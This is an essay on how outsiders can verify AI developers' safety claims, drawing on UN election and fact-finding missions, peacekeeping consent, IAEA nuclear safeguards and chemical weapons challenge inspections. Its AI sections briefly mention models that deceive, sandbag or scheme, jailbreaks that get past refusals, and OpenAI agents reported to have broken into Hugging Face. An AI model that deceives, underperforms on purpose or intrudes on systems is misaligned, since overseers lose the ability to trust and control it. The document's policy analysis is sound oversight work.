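# Consent and access in the outside verification of AI developers' safety claims

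## What it means to check a developer's safety claim from outside

Outside verification of AI safety claims means checking whether what a company says about the safety of its AI is true, without relying on the company's word alone. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train and run advanced AI models, publish reports on the risks of their new models and the safeguards around them. Customers, insurers and governments base decisions on these reports. Most of the underlying evidence stays inside the firms, so an outsider needs access to it to check a claim, and the developer usually decides who gets that access.

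### Four claims and the evidence for them

How much access a check needs depends on the claim. A developer might say that its released model refuses dangerous requests, that training did not reward the model for deception, that no stronger model is in unsupervised use inside the company, or that the model's weights are safe from theft. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever has a copy of them has the model.)

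Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's refusals, for example by asking for help with a nerve agent, but such tests are limited. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and this kind of testing has missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). An outside tester also cannot tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on how many requests a customer may send can leave too few trials for a statistically sound result. The developer has the filters and the usage logs, and only the developer can show that the version under test is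 the one its customers get.

The claim about deception concerns how the model was trained. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a program or another model scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. If a false but convincing answer scored well, training rewarded deception, whether or not anybody intended it. The evidence consists of the scoring rules, the training data, the records of each run and the versions of the model saved during training, all of which the developer holds. Conversation with the finished model could reveal that it deceives people, but not what it learned this from. Public disclosures do not provide this evidence either. According to the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, OpenAI did not disclose even the five largest public sources of data for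 its model.

A claim that no stronger model is in unsupervised internal use is harder still to check, because it covers everything the company runs, and an inspector who examines ten systems has not ruled out an eleventh. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this the completeness problem. Part of their answer is compute accounting, which means tracking a company's use of computing power closely enough to reveal a large undisclosed training run. They concede that this is technically difficult and that less demanding audits will have to take figures on computing power on trust. The public cannot test the claim, since the model in question is not on sale. But Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks of losing control of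 a model may arise during internal use, long before release.

A model's answers give no evidence about whether its weights are secure. To check that, an outsider needs to know who has permission to open the files, how the company has divided up its network, what the logs record about data leaving it, and how well the defences hold when hired testers try to break in. Again the developer has these records, and it has good reason to guard them, since a careless check could leak details that would help a thief and so make the weights less secure.

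### Verification, evaluation and audit

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, using evidence beyond the word of the party that made it. Brundage and colleagues similarly define it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give the amount of computing power used in training as an example. An outsider who only asks the head of security whether the weights are safe has not verified that they are.

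An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model produces working code for a cyberattack, whether or not the developer has made any claim about it. In an audit, the auditor systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then judges whether stated information is accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades for such audits, called AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence each supports.

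The three activities overlap, since a measurement can serve as evidence for or against a claim and an audit usually contains both. But good measurements do not guarantee that a claim is true. Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, so the laboratory readings could be accurate while the claim about the cars was false. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how a developer could game a fixed test. It also cites the tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. Outside checks are useful even when a developer is honest, because its staff can miss flaws in a system that nobody fully understands.

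Some work called third-party testing does not verify a developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's results, assessments that test the same safety claims by independent methods, and work that adds outside expertise to the developer's own team. A biologist who helps a developer design a better test of biological knowledge is doing the third kind of work, which may improve the test but does not check a safety claim.

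### Kinds of access

An evaluator is an outside person or body that tests a developer's models or examines its practices. Casper and colleagues borrow terms from software testing to describe how much access an evaluator has to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some inside information. White-box access is full access to the model's weights and internal computations, which lets the evaluator trace how the model arrives at an answer, or train it further to see which hidden abilities appear.

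Grey-box access covers a wide range, and writers define it differently. Charnock and colleagues sometimes count a view of the model's reasoning text as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues put source code, training data, internal test results and other documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, while other writers count internal documents and logs as grey-box. Having a separate category makes it clearer than the colour labels do that an evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still not know what data it was trained on.

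Time also limits outside checks. Charnock and colleagues treat it as one of three parts of access, along with the model and information about the model. They note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025.

Views differ on how much access an outsider should have by default. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and repeated queries are easy to run. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI law, arguing that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Black-box testing is at least a sensible start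 for checking the claim about refusals, but it gives little or no evidence about the other three claims, because that evidence is in records rather than in the model's answers.

One of three kinds of inside material that come up repeatedly is the checkpoint, a version of a model saved at a particular moment in training. Evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such a test could not have caught the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. With a series of checkpoints, an evaluator can look for when a behaviour first appeared.

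A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, often hidden from users. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving several organisations direct access to this text so that they could look for sandbagging (deliberately poor performance on a test) and scheming (covertly pursuing aims of the model's own). A weak final answer looks the same whether the model could not do the task or chose not to, but the reasoning may reveal which.

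A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It might start from the claim that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, then set out the test results, the assumptions behind them and the conditions under which the claim holds. A reviewer can look for weak steps, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. But the Frontier Model Forum itself warns that documents describe how a system is meant to work and give only a limited view of how it performs in practice. An evaluator can use a safety case to identify what to verify, but still has to verify it.

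### Good reasons for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit outside access. The most familiar is protecting trade secrets, which even modest access can reveal. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers have worked out details of a model's internal structure from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* states that, leaving resources aside, the stronger the access, the closer an auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

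The weights need protection for more than commercial reasons, because a company cannot recall a stolen model and the thief can run it without any of the safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues add that information about a model's size and training methods could help malicious actors build a similar one.

User privacy also restricts access to logs of real use, which are among the best evidence of how a model behaves but contain users' conversations. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information, so a developer may be legally unable to share a record even if it wants to.

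Some information is also dangerous in itself. A thorough test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may produce good questions, good answers and methods for getting past the safeguards. Government evaluators withhold such details too. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's aims and methods, but with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold sensitive weapons and cyber datasets and what they have learned about jailbreaks.

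Sources differ on how far these reasons justify limiting access. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and weights. Casper and colleagues think safeguards can make much deeper access possible, for example by letting an evaluator run any analysis on the model through a controlled interface without being able to copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues point to monitored devices and secure rooms on company premises, and observe that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and people hired to test their security. Charnock and colleagues also expect that developers can manage most of the risk. They add that some of the technical tools probably have to become more efficient before they work reliably at scale, and that supervising evaluators takes staff time.

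On balance, the reasons for secrecy support limiting how outsiders see the evidence and what they publish much more than they support showing them nothing. But a genuine reason and a pretext can look alike from outside. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo Research because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. An evaluator who has not seen the material cannot easily judge which of these reasons applies.

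### Three bases of access and two decisions

Outsiders can gain access in three ways. Case-by-case consent is agreement to one mission or test, and the party that gives it can refuse next time. Standing consent is given once, by treaty or contract, and covers later inspections without a new invitation. Compelled access is required by law, with a penalty for refusal.

Political pressure can make it hard to distinguish access by consent from compelled access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary. A company that has made such a commitment may be embarrassed to refuse access, but as long as refusal carries no legal penalty,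 access still depends on the company's consent.

Consent also covers two separate decisions: whether to let outsiders in, and whether to let them see particular evidence, question staff and publish what they find. A developer can agree to the first and allow very little of the second. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will place evaluators inside the company, describes both decisions. OpenAI approves the individuals who enter, then decides separately on each request for further access, and may ask for material to be redacted from the report before publication. The distinction also applies to the other bases for access. A law could entitle a regulator to demand documents without giving it the right to question employees.

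Anderljung and colleagues listed four things a developer must give up some control over for scrutiny to be independent: who carries it out and who pays them, what they investigate and how, what access they get, and what happens to the results. Adding refusal to their list leads to four questions that apply to any arrangement, whether the inspected party is a company or a state.

- Who decides on entry? Anderljung and colleagues say that whoever controls access holds "de-facto veto power" over any scrutiny. Choosing and paying the evaluators is a quieter form of the same control, because an evaluator who hopes for a second invitation has a motive to be gentle.
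- What may the outsiders see? This is a matter of scope, meaning the questions, systems, dates and records that they are allowed to examine, as well as of black, grey or white boxes. White-box access to one model says nothing about a different model that lies outside the scope.
- What may they publish? Brundage and colleagues would accept a redacted report for the public if the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, received the full text. Readers of the public version then need to know what kind of evidence is missing and whether its absence affects the conclusions.
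- What follows a refusal? There may be a fine, a public statement that the developer refused, or no consequence at all. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, in line with established standards in financial auditing. That gives a refusal a cost even without a law behind it, provided that customers, insurers or governments act on the auditor's conclusion.

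## UN missions that need the state's request or consent

The United Nations has no general right to enter a member state to watch an election, investigate a massacre or station peacekeepers, so it usually needs the state's consent in each case. This rule follows from state sovereignty, the principle that a government has authority over its own territory and that outsiders may not act there without its permission.

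### Where the rule comes from

The rule for elections dates from 1991, when the General Assembly set up a framework for electoral assistance. As the United Nations (2019) restated it, the UN assists only if the state asks or if the General Assembly or the Security Council gives it a mandate. Much of this assistance is technical, such as designing ballot papers or registering voters. Judging an election is more sensitive, and the United Nations policy *UN Electoral Assistance* (2022) sets stricter conditions for most forms of it.

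| Activity | What it requires | What the UN may conclude | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision, in which key steps may need the UN's approval | Mandate from the General Assembly or Security Council | An assessment of the process and results | Namibia, 1989 |
| Observation of the whole process | Mandate from the General Assembly or Security Council | A public statement on the process, but as a rule not on the outcome | Fiji, 2001; Burundi, 2015 |
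| Expert panel, usually three to five senior figures | The state's request and approval by a senior UN official | A report that normally stays confidential | Algeria, 2017; Venezuela, 2021 |
| Certification | Mandate from the General Assembly or Security Council | A public verdict on whether the election was credible | Timor-Leste, 2007; Côte d'Ivoire, 2010 |

The expert panel is the easiest of these to arrange because it needs no vote by other states, but the public may never learn what it found. Even with a mandate, observers need the host's cooperation, because the national electoral authorities must accredit them, generally after an invitation. The UN can also help observers from other organisations without a mandate, according to the United Nations (2024), but in that role it makes no public judgement of its own.

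A similar rule covers investigations of disputes that might threaten peace. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Fact-finding by the United Nations* (1991) requires a state's prior consent before a mission is sent to its territory, subject to the UN Charter, which allows the Security Council to impose binding measures. Some of the weapons inspections in the next section came about through such measures. A state that refuses a mission should give its reasons "if it deems it appropriate" and keep the decision under review, but the declaration sets no penalty for refusing.

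Its terms are more generous to a mission that the state has admitted. The investigators should have access to all relevant places and people, nobody should suffer for talking to them, and they may not take instructions from any government. If the UN publishes the results, the state can have its own views published too. This right of reply is much weaker than a right to remove material from the report.

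### Kursk and the question of whose consent counts

In August 2024 Ukrainian forces took control of part of Russia's Kursk region. On 14 August the UN's human rights office asked Russia for access to the Russian areas affected by the fighting, as DW's *Ukraine updates* reported. Russia had not granted it by the end of the month, according to Security Council Report (2024), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

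On 16 September, Ukraine's foreign minister invited the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross to join humanitarian efforts in the area and witness Ukraine's compliance with the laws of war. The UN's spokesman replied the same day that the UN was ready to go but "would need authorization from the Russian Federation", according to TASS's *UN officials need Russia's authorization to visit Kursk Region* (2024). TASS is a Russian state agency, but Security Council Report reports the same answer. The Kremlin's spokesman called the invitation "pure provocation", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kremlin reacts to Ukraine inviting Red Cross and UN to Russia's Kursk* (2024).

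The UN treated consent as belonging to Russia, which had legal authority over the land, even though Ukraine's soldiers held it and could have let the monitors in. If the UN had accepted Ukraine's invitation, an invading army could in effect have authorized international missions on another country's soil. Euromaidan Press' *UN says it won't send a monitoring mission to Ukraine-controlled areas* complained, understandably, that the UN was "effectively denying its own agency". Because the UN declined, it did not check Ukraine's claim about its own troops' conduct on the spot, although Ukraine had asked it to. The Security Council was unlikely to override Russia, which has a veto there.

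### Burundi and a finding against the host

Burundi is a better test of whether an invited mission can criticise the government that invited it. The government asked the UN to send observers for the period before, during and after its 2015 elections. According to a United Nations press release, the Security Council took note of the request in 2014 and asked the Secretary-General to set up the mission. The United Nations Electoral Observation Mission in Burundi (MENUB) began work on 1 January 2015.

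In April President Pierre Nkurunziza announced that he would run for a third term, which opponents considered unconstitutional. Protests followed, then a failed coup in May. The European Union and the Carter Center, an American nonprofit, suspended and later ended their observation missions, which left MENUB as the only international observer mission at the parliamentary and communal elections of 29 June.

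MENUB stated three days later that the environment had not been "conducive for free, credible and inclusive elections". It reported widespread fear and intimidation in parts of the country and growing restrictions on the opposition and the press. Nkurunziza won the presidential election on 21 July. MENUB's *Preliminary Statement* (2015) on that election reached much the same conclusion, but said that the electoral commission had prepared adequately and most Burundians had voted peacefully. In December the Secretary-General told the Security Council that the conditions for a credible and transparent process had not been in place.

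The Burundi mission shows that an invited mission can report against its host while still in the country. It probably helped that the Security Council had set the mandate, the UN had chosen the staff, and a public statement was a standard part of the job. The timing may also have mattered, since the government requested the mission more than a year before the third-term crisis, when it could not know how bad the report would be. But this is thin evidence for a general rule, because the UN had observed only one other election since the mid-1990s, Fiji's in 2001.

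MENUB also could not observe the whole election. On the day of the presidential vote, its 21 teams visited 249 polling stations in 67 of the country's 119 municipalities. Security restrictions, conflicting information from local officials and last-minute word-of-mouth instructions from the electoral commission kept observers from watching officials add up all the results. In several places they saw result sheets arrive at the municipal offices in open envelopes or otherwise unsealed. Nobody had posted the results at the polling stations MENUB watched, so an outsider could not easily compare the local counts with the national total. MENUB could therefore report much more about the conditions of the election than about whether officials had added up the votes correctly.

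Despite the finding, Burundi's Constitutional Court declared Nkurunziza the winner on 28 July, one day after MENUB's statement, and he took office on 20 August. The United Nations (2015) records that the European Union imposed sanctions on four Burundian security officers that October, but for violence against civilians rather than the conduct of the polls.

### How a host can consent and still obstruct

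Peacekeeping offers a longer record of how missions and their hosts deal with each other after the mission arrives. *Host-Country Consent in UN Peacekeeping* (Gregory and Sharland, 2023) describes the consent of the parties to a conflict as one of peacekeeping's core principles, and dates the practice to the first mission in 1948. A host can also end a mission. In June 2023 Mali's foreign minister asked the Security Council to withdraw the UN mission there, and even the mission's strongest supporters on the Council had to agree.

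More often the host lets the mission stay and makes its work difficult. Sebastián and Gorur (2018), in *U.N. Peacekeeping & Host-State Consent*, a study for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, divide consent into three elements:

- acquiescence to the mission's presence
- acceptance of its mandate, meaning the tasks that the Security Council has given it
- commitment to the political process, such as a peace agreement, that the mission is there to support

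They call consent strong when a government offers all of these, weak when it accepts the mission's presence but its support for the mandate or the political process is uncertain, and compromised when even its acceptance of the mission's presence is in doubt. Formally, a government either consents or doesn't, so it can truthfully say it has agreed to a mission while doing its best to make it fail.

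Côte d'Ivoire under President Laurent Gbagbo is their example of weak consent. Gbagbo valued the peacekeepers who arrived in 2004 as a buffer against rebels, but saw both the mission and the peace agreement it supported as an affront to his authority. His government refused to cooperate with much of the mandate, and in 2007 he made a separate deal with the rebels that sidelined the UN.

Some governments limit a mission before it deploys. In 2007 Chad's government used long negotiations to remove much of the mission's political role. Sudan, in effect, had a say in who would inspect it. It eventually accepted peacekeepers in Darfur on condition that all the troops were African, and even then it rejected some nationalities. It blocked a well-equipped Norwegian contingent while admitting troops from friendly governments that were unlikely to challenge it.

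Once the peacekeepers were in Darfur, Sudan could obstruct them by holding up supplies and visas. As of March 2017, customs officials were holding 182 UN shipments, and 292 visa requests made since January 2016 were still pending. A UN official told Sebastián and Gorur that supplies and visas stopped for a few months whenever the mission published a human rights report the government disliked. The presence of security and militia representatives also severely undermined the UN's investigation of allegations that Sudanese forces had committed mass rape in the village of Tabit in 2014.

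Peacekeeping missions have a written agreement with the host, called a status of forces agreement, which covers matters such as freedom of movement. But Sebastián and Gorur point out that these agreements provide no remedy for violations and no way to settle disputes about them. A mission whose vehicles cannot get through a checkpoint has to rely on diplomacy.

Such pressure can also change what a mission reports. Sebastián and Gorur warn of "self-censorship" in missions that depend heavily on the host's cooperation. In 2014, critics accused the Darfur mission of failing to report accurately on crimes by government forces, and peacekeepers in South Sudan grew too close to the government before the civil war there. Where consent is compromised, a mission may carry out the tasks that suit the government but none that threaten it. It then gives the government some respectability and may do more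 harm than no mission at all.

Côte d'Ivoire is also the main counterexample. The head of the UN mission had a mandate to certify the 2010 presidential election, and when a court that Gbagbo controlled tried to reverse the result, he rejected its decision and recognised Gbagbo's opponent, Alassane Ouattara. Gbagbo demanded that the mission leave. It stayed, because other governments had recognised Ouattara as president and Gbagbo therefore no longer had the authority to withdraw consent. The mission was able to contradict its host because it had a clear duty to give a verdict and powerful backers supported it once it did.

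### Inquiries without entry

An investigation can sometimes go ahead even when a government refuses entry. The 1991 declaration defines fact-finding as any activity that aims at detailed knowledge of the facts, and requires a state's consent only for sending a mission onto its territory. The UN's Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, relied on the same distinction when it set up inquiries into North Korea, Syria and Myanmar. None of those governments let the investigators work freely inside the country, so the investigators gathered evidence from outside.

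The commission of inquiry on North Korea, which reported in February 2014, heard more than 80 witnesses at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington and held more than 240 confidential interviews. It also used satellite images to corroborate accounts of political prison camps. It found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that the state had committed crimes against humanity, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. It could not count the prisoners, and estimated their number at between 80,000 and 120,000.

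The fact-finding mission on Myanmar used the same standard. Its August 2018 report drew on 875 in-depth interviews, along with satellite images, photographs, videos and documents. The images were good evidence that hundreds of villages in Rakhine State had been burned or otherwise destroyed, which the government could hardly hide from satellites. They could not show how many people had died, so the mission could only say that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative. It found enough evidence to justify investigating and prosecuting senior generals for genocide, but left their guilt for a court to decide.

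The commission on Syria could not settle some questions without physical samples. In a report of June 2013, based on 430 interviews and other evidence, it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used limited quantities of toxic chemicals. It could not determine which chemicals, how they had been delivered or who had used them, and it noted that firm conclusions would require samples from the victims or the sites. Refugees could describe the symptoms they had seen, but even hundreds more interviews would not have replaced those samples.

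These inquiries were strongest on events that many people had witnessed or that left large visible traces, and weaker on exact numbers, physical evidence and orders given in private. Most of their witnesses had managed to leave, and their experiences may differ from those of people who stayed. However, the investigators could compare independent accounts with one another and with the images.

### How far an AI developer resembles a state

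An AI developer controls its offices, computers and records much as a government controls its territory, though it is not sovereign. An invited evaluator depends on the developer for access and often for the means to do the work. A developer could obstruct an evaluator in ways similar to the obstruction in Darfur, such as by providing accounts late, taking weeks to find logs, or having a manager sit in on staff interviews.

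The three elements of consent carry over fairly well to AI evaluation. A developer acquiesces to an evaluator's presence when it issues a badge and a login. It accepts the mandate if it also lets the evaluator pursue awkward questions and publish the answers. Willingness to act on the findings, for instance by delaying a release, is the closest equivalent to commitment to a political process. A developer could consent only to the evaluator's presence and still announce that outside experts had examined its safety practices. Customers could not tell this from strong consent unless they knew the terms.

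Two of the terms MENUB had in Burundi would probably help evaluators too. Its mandate came from a body that the host did not control, and everybody knew before it arrived that it had a duty to publish. OpenAI, by contrast, approves the individual evaluators and can ask for redactions, as Transluce has described. A contract could protect an evaluator's right to publish critical conclusions, but the evaluator would not have the Security Council's support if the developer broke it. Sebastián and Gorur advise missions with strong consent to start early on the tasks that the host may not welcome, because cooperation is often best at the beginning. An evaluator newly arrived at a company could reasonably do the same.

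The comparison fails because states and companies get their right to refuse from different sources. Russia could withhold consent in Kursk because no higher authority could readily overrule it. A company's rights come from the law of a state, which can require the company to open its records, within constitutional limits. The UN's request rule therefore doesn't support always requiring a developer's consent. A developer has to rely on narrower reasons for refusing, such as trade secrets, users' privacy or the security of its model weights, and a legislature or court can weigh each of these against the public interest in verification.

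The difference in evidence mostly favours the developer. Former employees can testify, much as refugees do, and satellites can photograph a data centre. But satellite images can't show which behaviour a training run rewarded, or whether staff are using an unreleased model without supervision. On claims like these, an outside inquiry would soon be in the Syria commission's position, with plausible testimony but no samples.

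## Inspections accepted in advance or imposed

Some inspectors can enter a country without a new invitation, either because its government agreed to inspections in a treaty or because the UN Security Council ordered it to accept them. Unlike the UN missions that need a state's request, these inspectors should get in even when the government would rather keep them out. Whether they do depends largely on the consequences the government would face for refusing.

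### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model agreement, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, sets out a system much like financial accounting. The state reports all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Inspectors then compare the reports with the records, take their own measurements, and use seals and surveillance to detect whether anyone has moved material.

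The agreement provides for three kinds of inspection, and an optional Additional Protocol adds a fourth kind of visit.

| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the state's first report, later changes, and material entering or leaving the country | Places where the reports indicate nuclear material | At least a week, or 24 hours for material crossing the border |
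| Routine | To check reports against records and measure the material | Agreed points in declared facilities | 24 hours for the most sensitive material, otherwise a week; some visits unannounced |
| Special | To follow up when the state's information is inadequate | Additional places, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |
| Complementary access, under the Additional Protocol | To look for undeclared material or resolve inconsistencies | Any building on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere | Usually 24 hours, or two hours at a site that inspectors are already visiting |

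The Additional Protocol is largely a response to Iraq, where inspectors uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Kerr and Nikitin (2017) of the US Congressional Research Service, annual inspections of declared facilities had almost entirely missed it. This is another case of the completeness problem, because the records for the declared sites could be accurate and still leave out the sites that mattered.

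The IAEA's board approved the protocol in 1997. States are free not to sign it, but it binds them once it is in force. By March 2023 it was in force in 141 states, according to the IAEA. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that the two-hour notice can be shorter in exceptional circumstances. A state probably could not dismantle a row of centrifuges and remove every trace of uranium in two hours, though it may have time to lock up some papers.

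States keep some control even under these agreements. A state can reject individual inspectors, although repeated refusals go to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. The state's officials may accompany inspectors as long as they don't delay them. The agency must protect industrial secrets, and it can publish summarised information only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

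Before the protocol existed, special inspections were the agency's main tool for investigating undeclared sites, and a dispute with North Korea showed their limits. In 1992 the agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store waste from the separation. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

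Under the model agreement, inspectors need the state's agreement to visit additional places, but if access is essential and urgent, the board can call on the state to provide it without delay. The board did this on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and in April the board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, and the agency never carried out the special inspection. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

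The samples still gave other governments good reason to distrust North Korea's declaration, and the refusal strengthened that distrust. But without access to the waste, the agency could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had made.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and in 2021 it ended its voluntary application of the protocol. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several of Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium. The agency has been unable to verify where that material is since then.

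Geo News' *UN nuclear watchdog calls for full cooperation from Iran* (2025) reported that inspectors visited some undamaged sites later that year. In September 2026 they went to the Bushehr power plant but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to go there the next day, but the attacks began that day, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

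Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened to attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The worry has some basis, since a precise account of where the uranium is would also help somebody planning to bomb it. However, when a state needs to limit access further in unusual circumstances, the model agreement requires the state and the agency to agree promptly on arrangements that still let the agency do its job. The agency has proposed gradual steps of this kind, but Iran has not accepted a timetable for the inspectors' return.

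Diplomatic pressure has not changed this. In June 2026 the board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand information and access (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). In September it referred Iran to the Security Council, a step that *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (Indian Defense News, 2026) describes as more political than practical, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. On 19 November four Western governments again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

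The IAEA reported in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. As Libnanews points out, this is a failure of verification, not evidence of diversion. If a developer kept an evaluator from its logs, the evaluator could likewise call a claim unverified but not false.

### Chemical weapons and the challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its member states a remarkably strong right. Any of them can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory if it suspects a violation, and the accused state must allow it. The rules are in Article IX, under US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in a detailed annex, under US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. A challenge inspection would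 go roughly as follows:

1. The requesting state identifies the site and submits the information behind its suspicion to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspection.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three-quarters of all its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.
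3. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.
4. The state must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival. It can propose a different boundary for the site, as long as that includes the whole area in the request. If the two sides still disagree after another 72 hours, the state's proposal applies.
5. Meanwhile the inspectors monitor the exits and can take air and soil samples around the boundary. They can check departing vehicles, but not people or private passenger cars.
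6. The state must provide access inside the requested area within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.
7. The final report includes the facts found and an assessment of how much access the inspectors received. It goes to all member states.

The voting rule in the second step matters because the inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas UN election observers need a vote in their favour. But a state that takes all the time each deadline allows could have about five days between learning of the inspection and letting anyone inside.

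### Managed access

A state may reasonably worry that foreign inspectors will see military or commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention deals with this through managed access, under which the state can restrict what inspectors see but has to help them answer their question in another way. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the results do not reveal what else the plant makes. If there are too many sensitive buildings to open, the inspectors can choose some at random.

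A state that restricts access, for example by covering a machine, must make every reasonable effort to show that what it withholds has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover or let inspectors look from the doorway. It can't invoke national security to conceal a violation.

The inspected state also sees the draft report and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff consider the changes it proposes but decide for themselves which to adopt. How much a reader can trust an AI evaluation likewise depends heavily on whether the company or the evaluator makes the final decision on redactions.

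### Why no state has used the right

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, an undated guide that was still online in July 2025, reports that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. There was still no public sign of a request by late November 2026, despite serious allegations that Sudan's army had used chlorine as a weapon.

In July 2026 the United States demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors in Sudan, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). It could have requested a challenge inspection itself. In September, The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026) reported that several countries had instead taken the formal step of asking Sudan for clarification. On 24 November the OPCW's head said Sudan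 had still not provided enough detail, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain asked Sudan to complete a national investigation, although the United States had said this was no substitute for an independent one.

Governments rarely explain why they have not used the procedure, but its rules suggest several likely reasons. The accuser has to submit its evidence, which could expose an intelligence source. The accused might remove evidence in the days before inspectors enter, and would then benefit from a report that they found nothing. The Executive Council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making it pay some of the costs. The accuser may also expect a retaliatory request to inspect one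 of its own sites. Sanctions avoid most of these problems, since the United States could impose them on Sudan based on its own assessment.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites in April 2018. That would at least have tested the procedure. The right to request one, though unused, may still deter some violations, but there is no good way to measure this. A similar right to demand an inspection of an AI developer could also go unused if only rival companies with secrets of their own could invoke it.

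### Australian prisons

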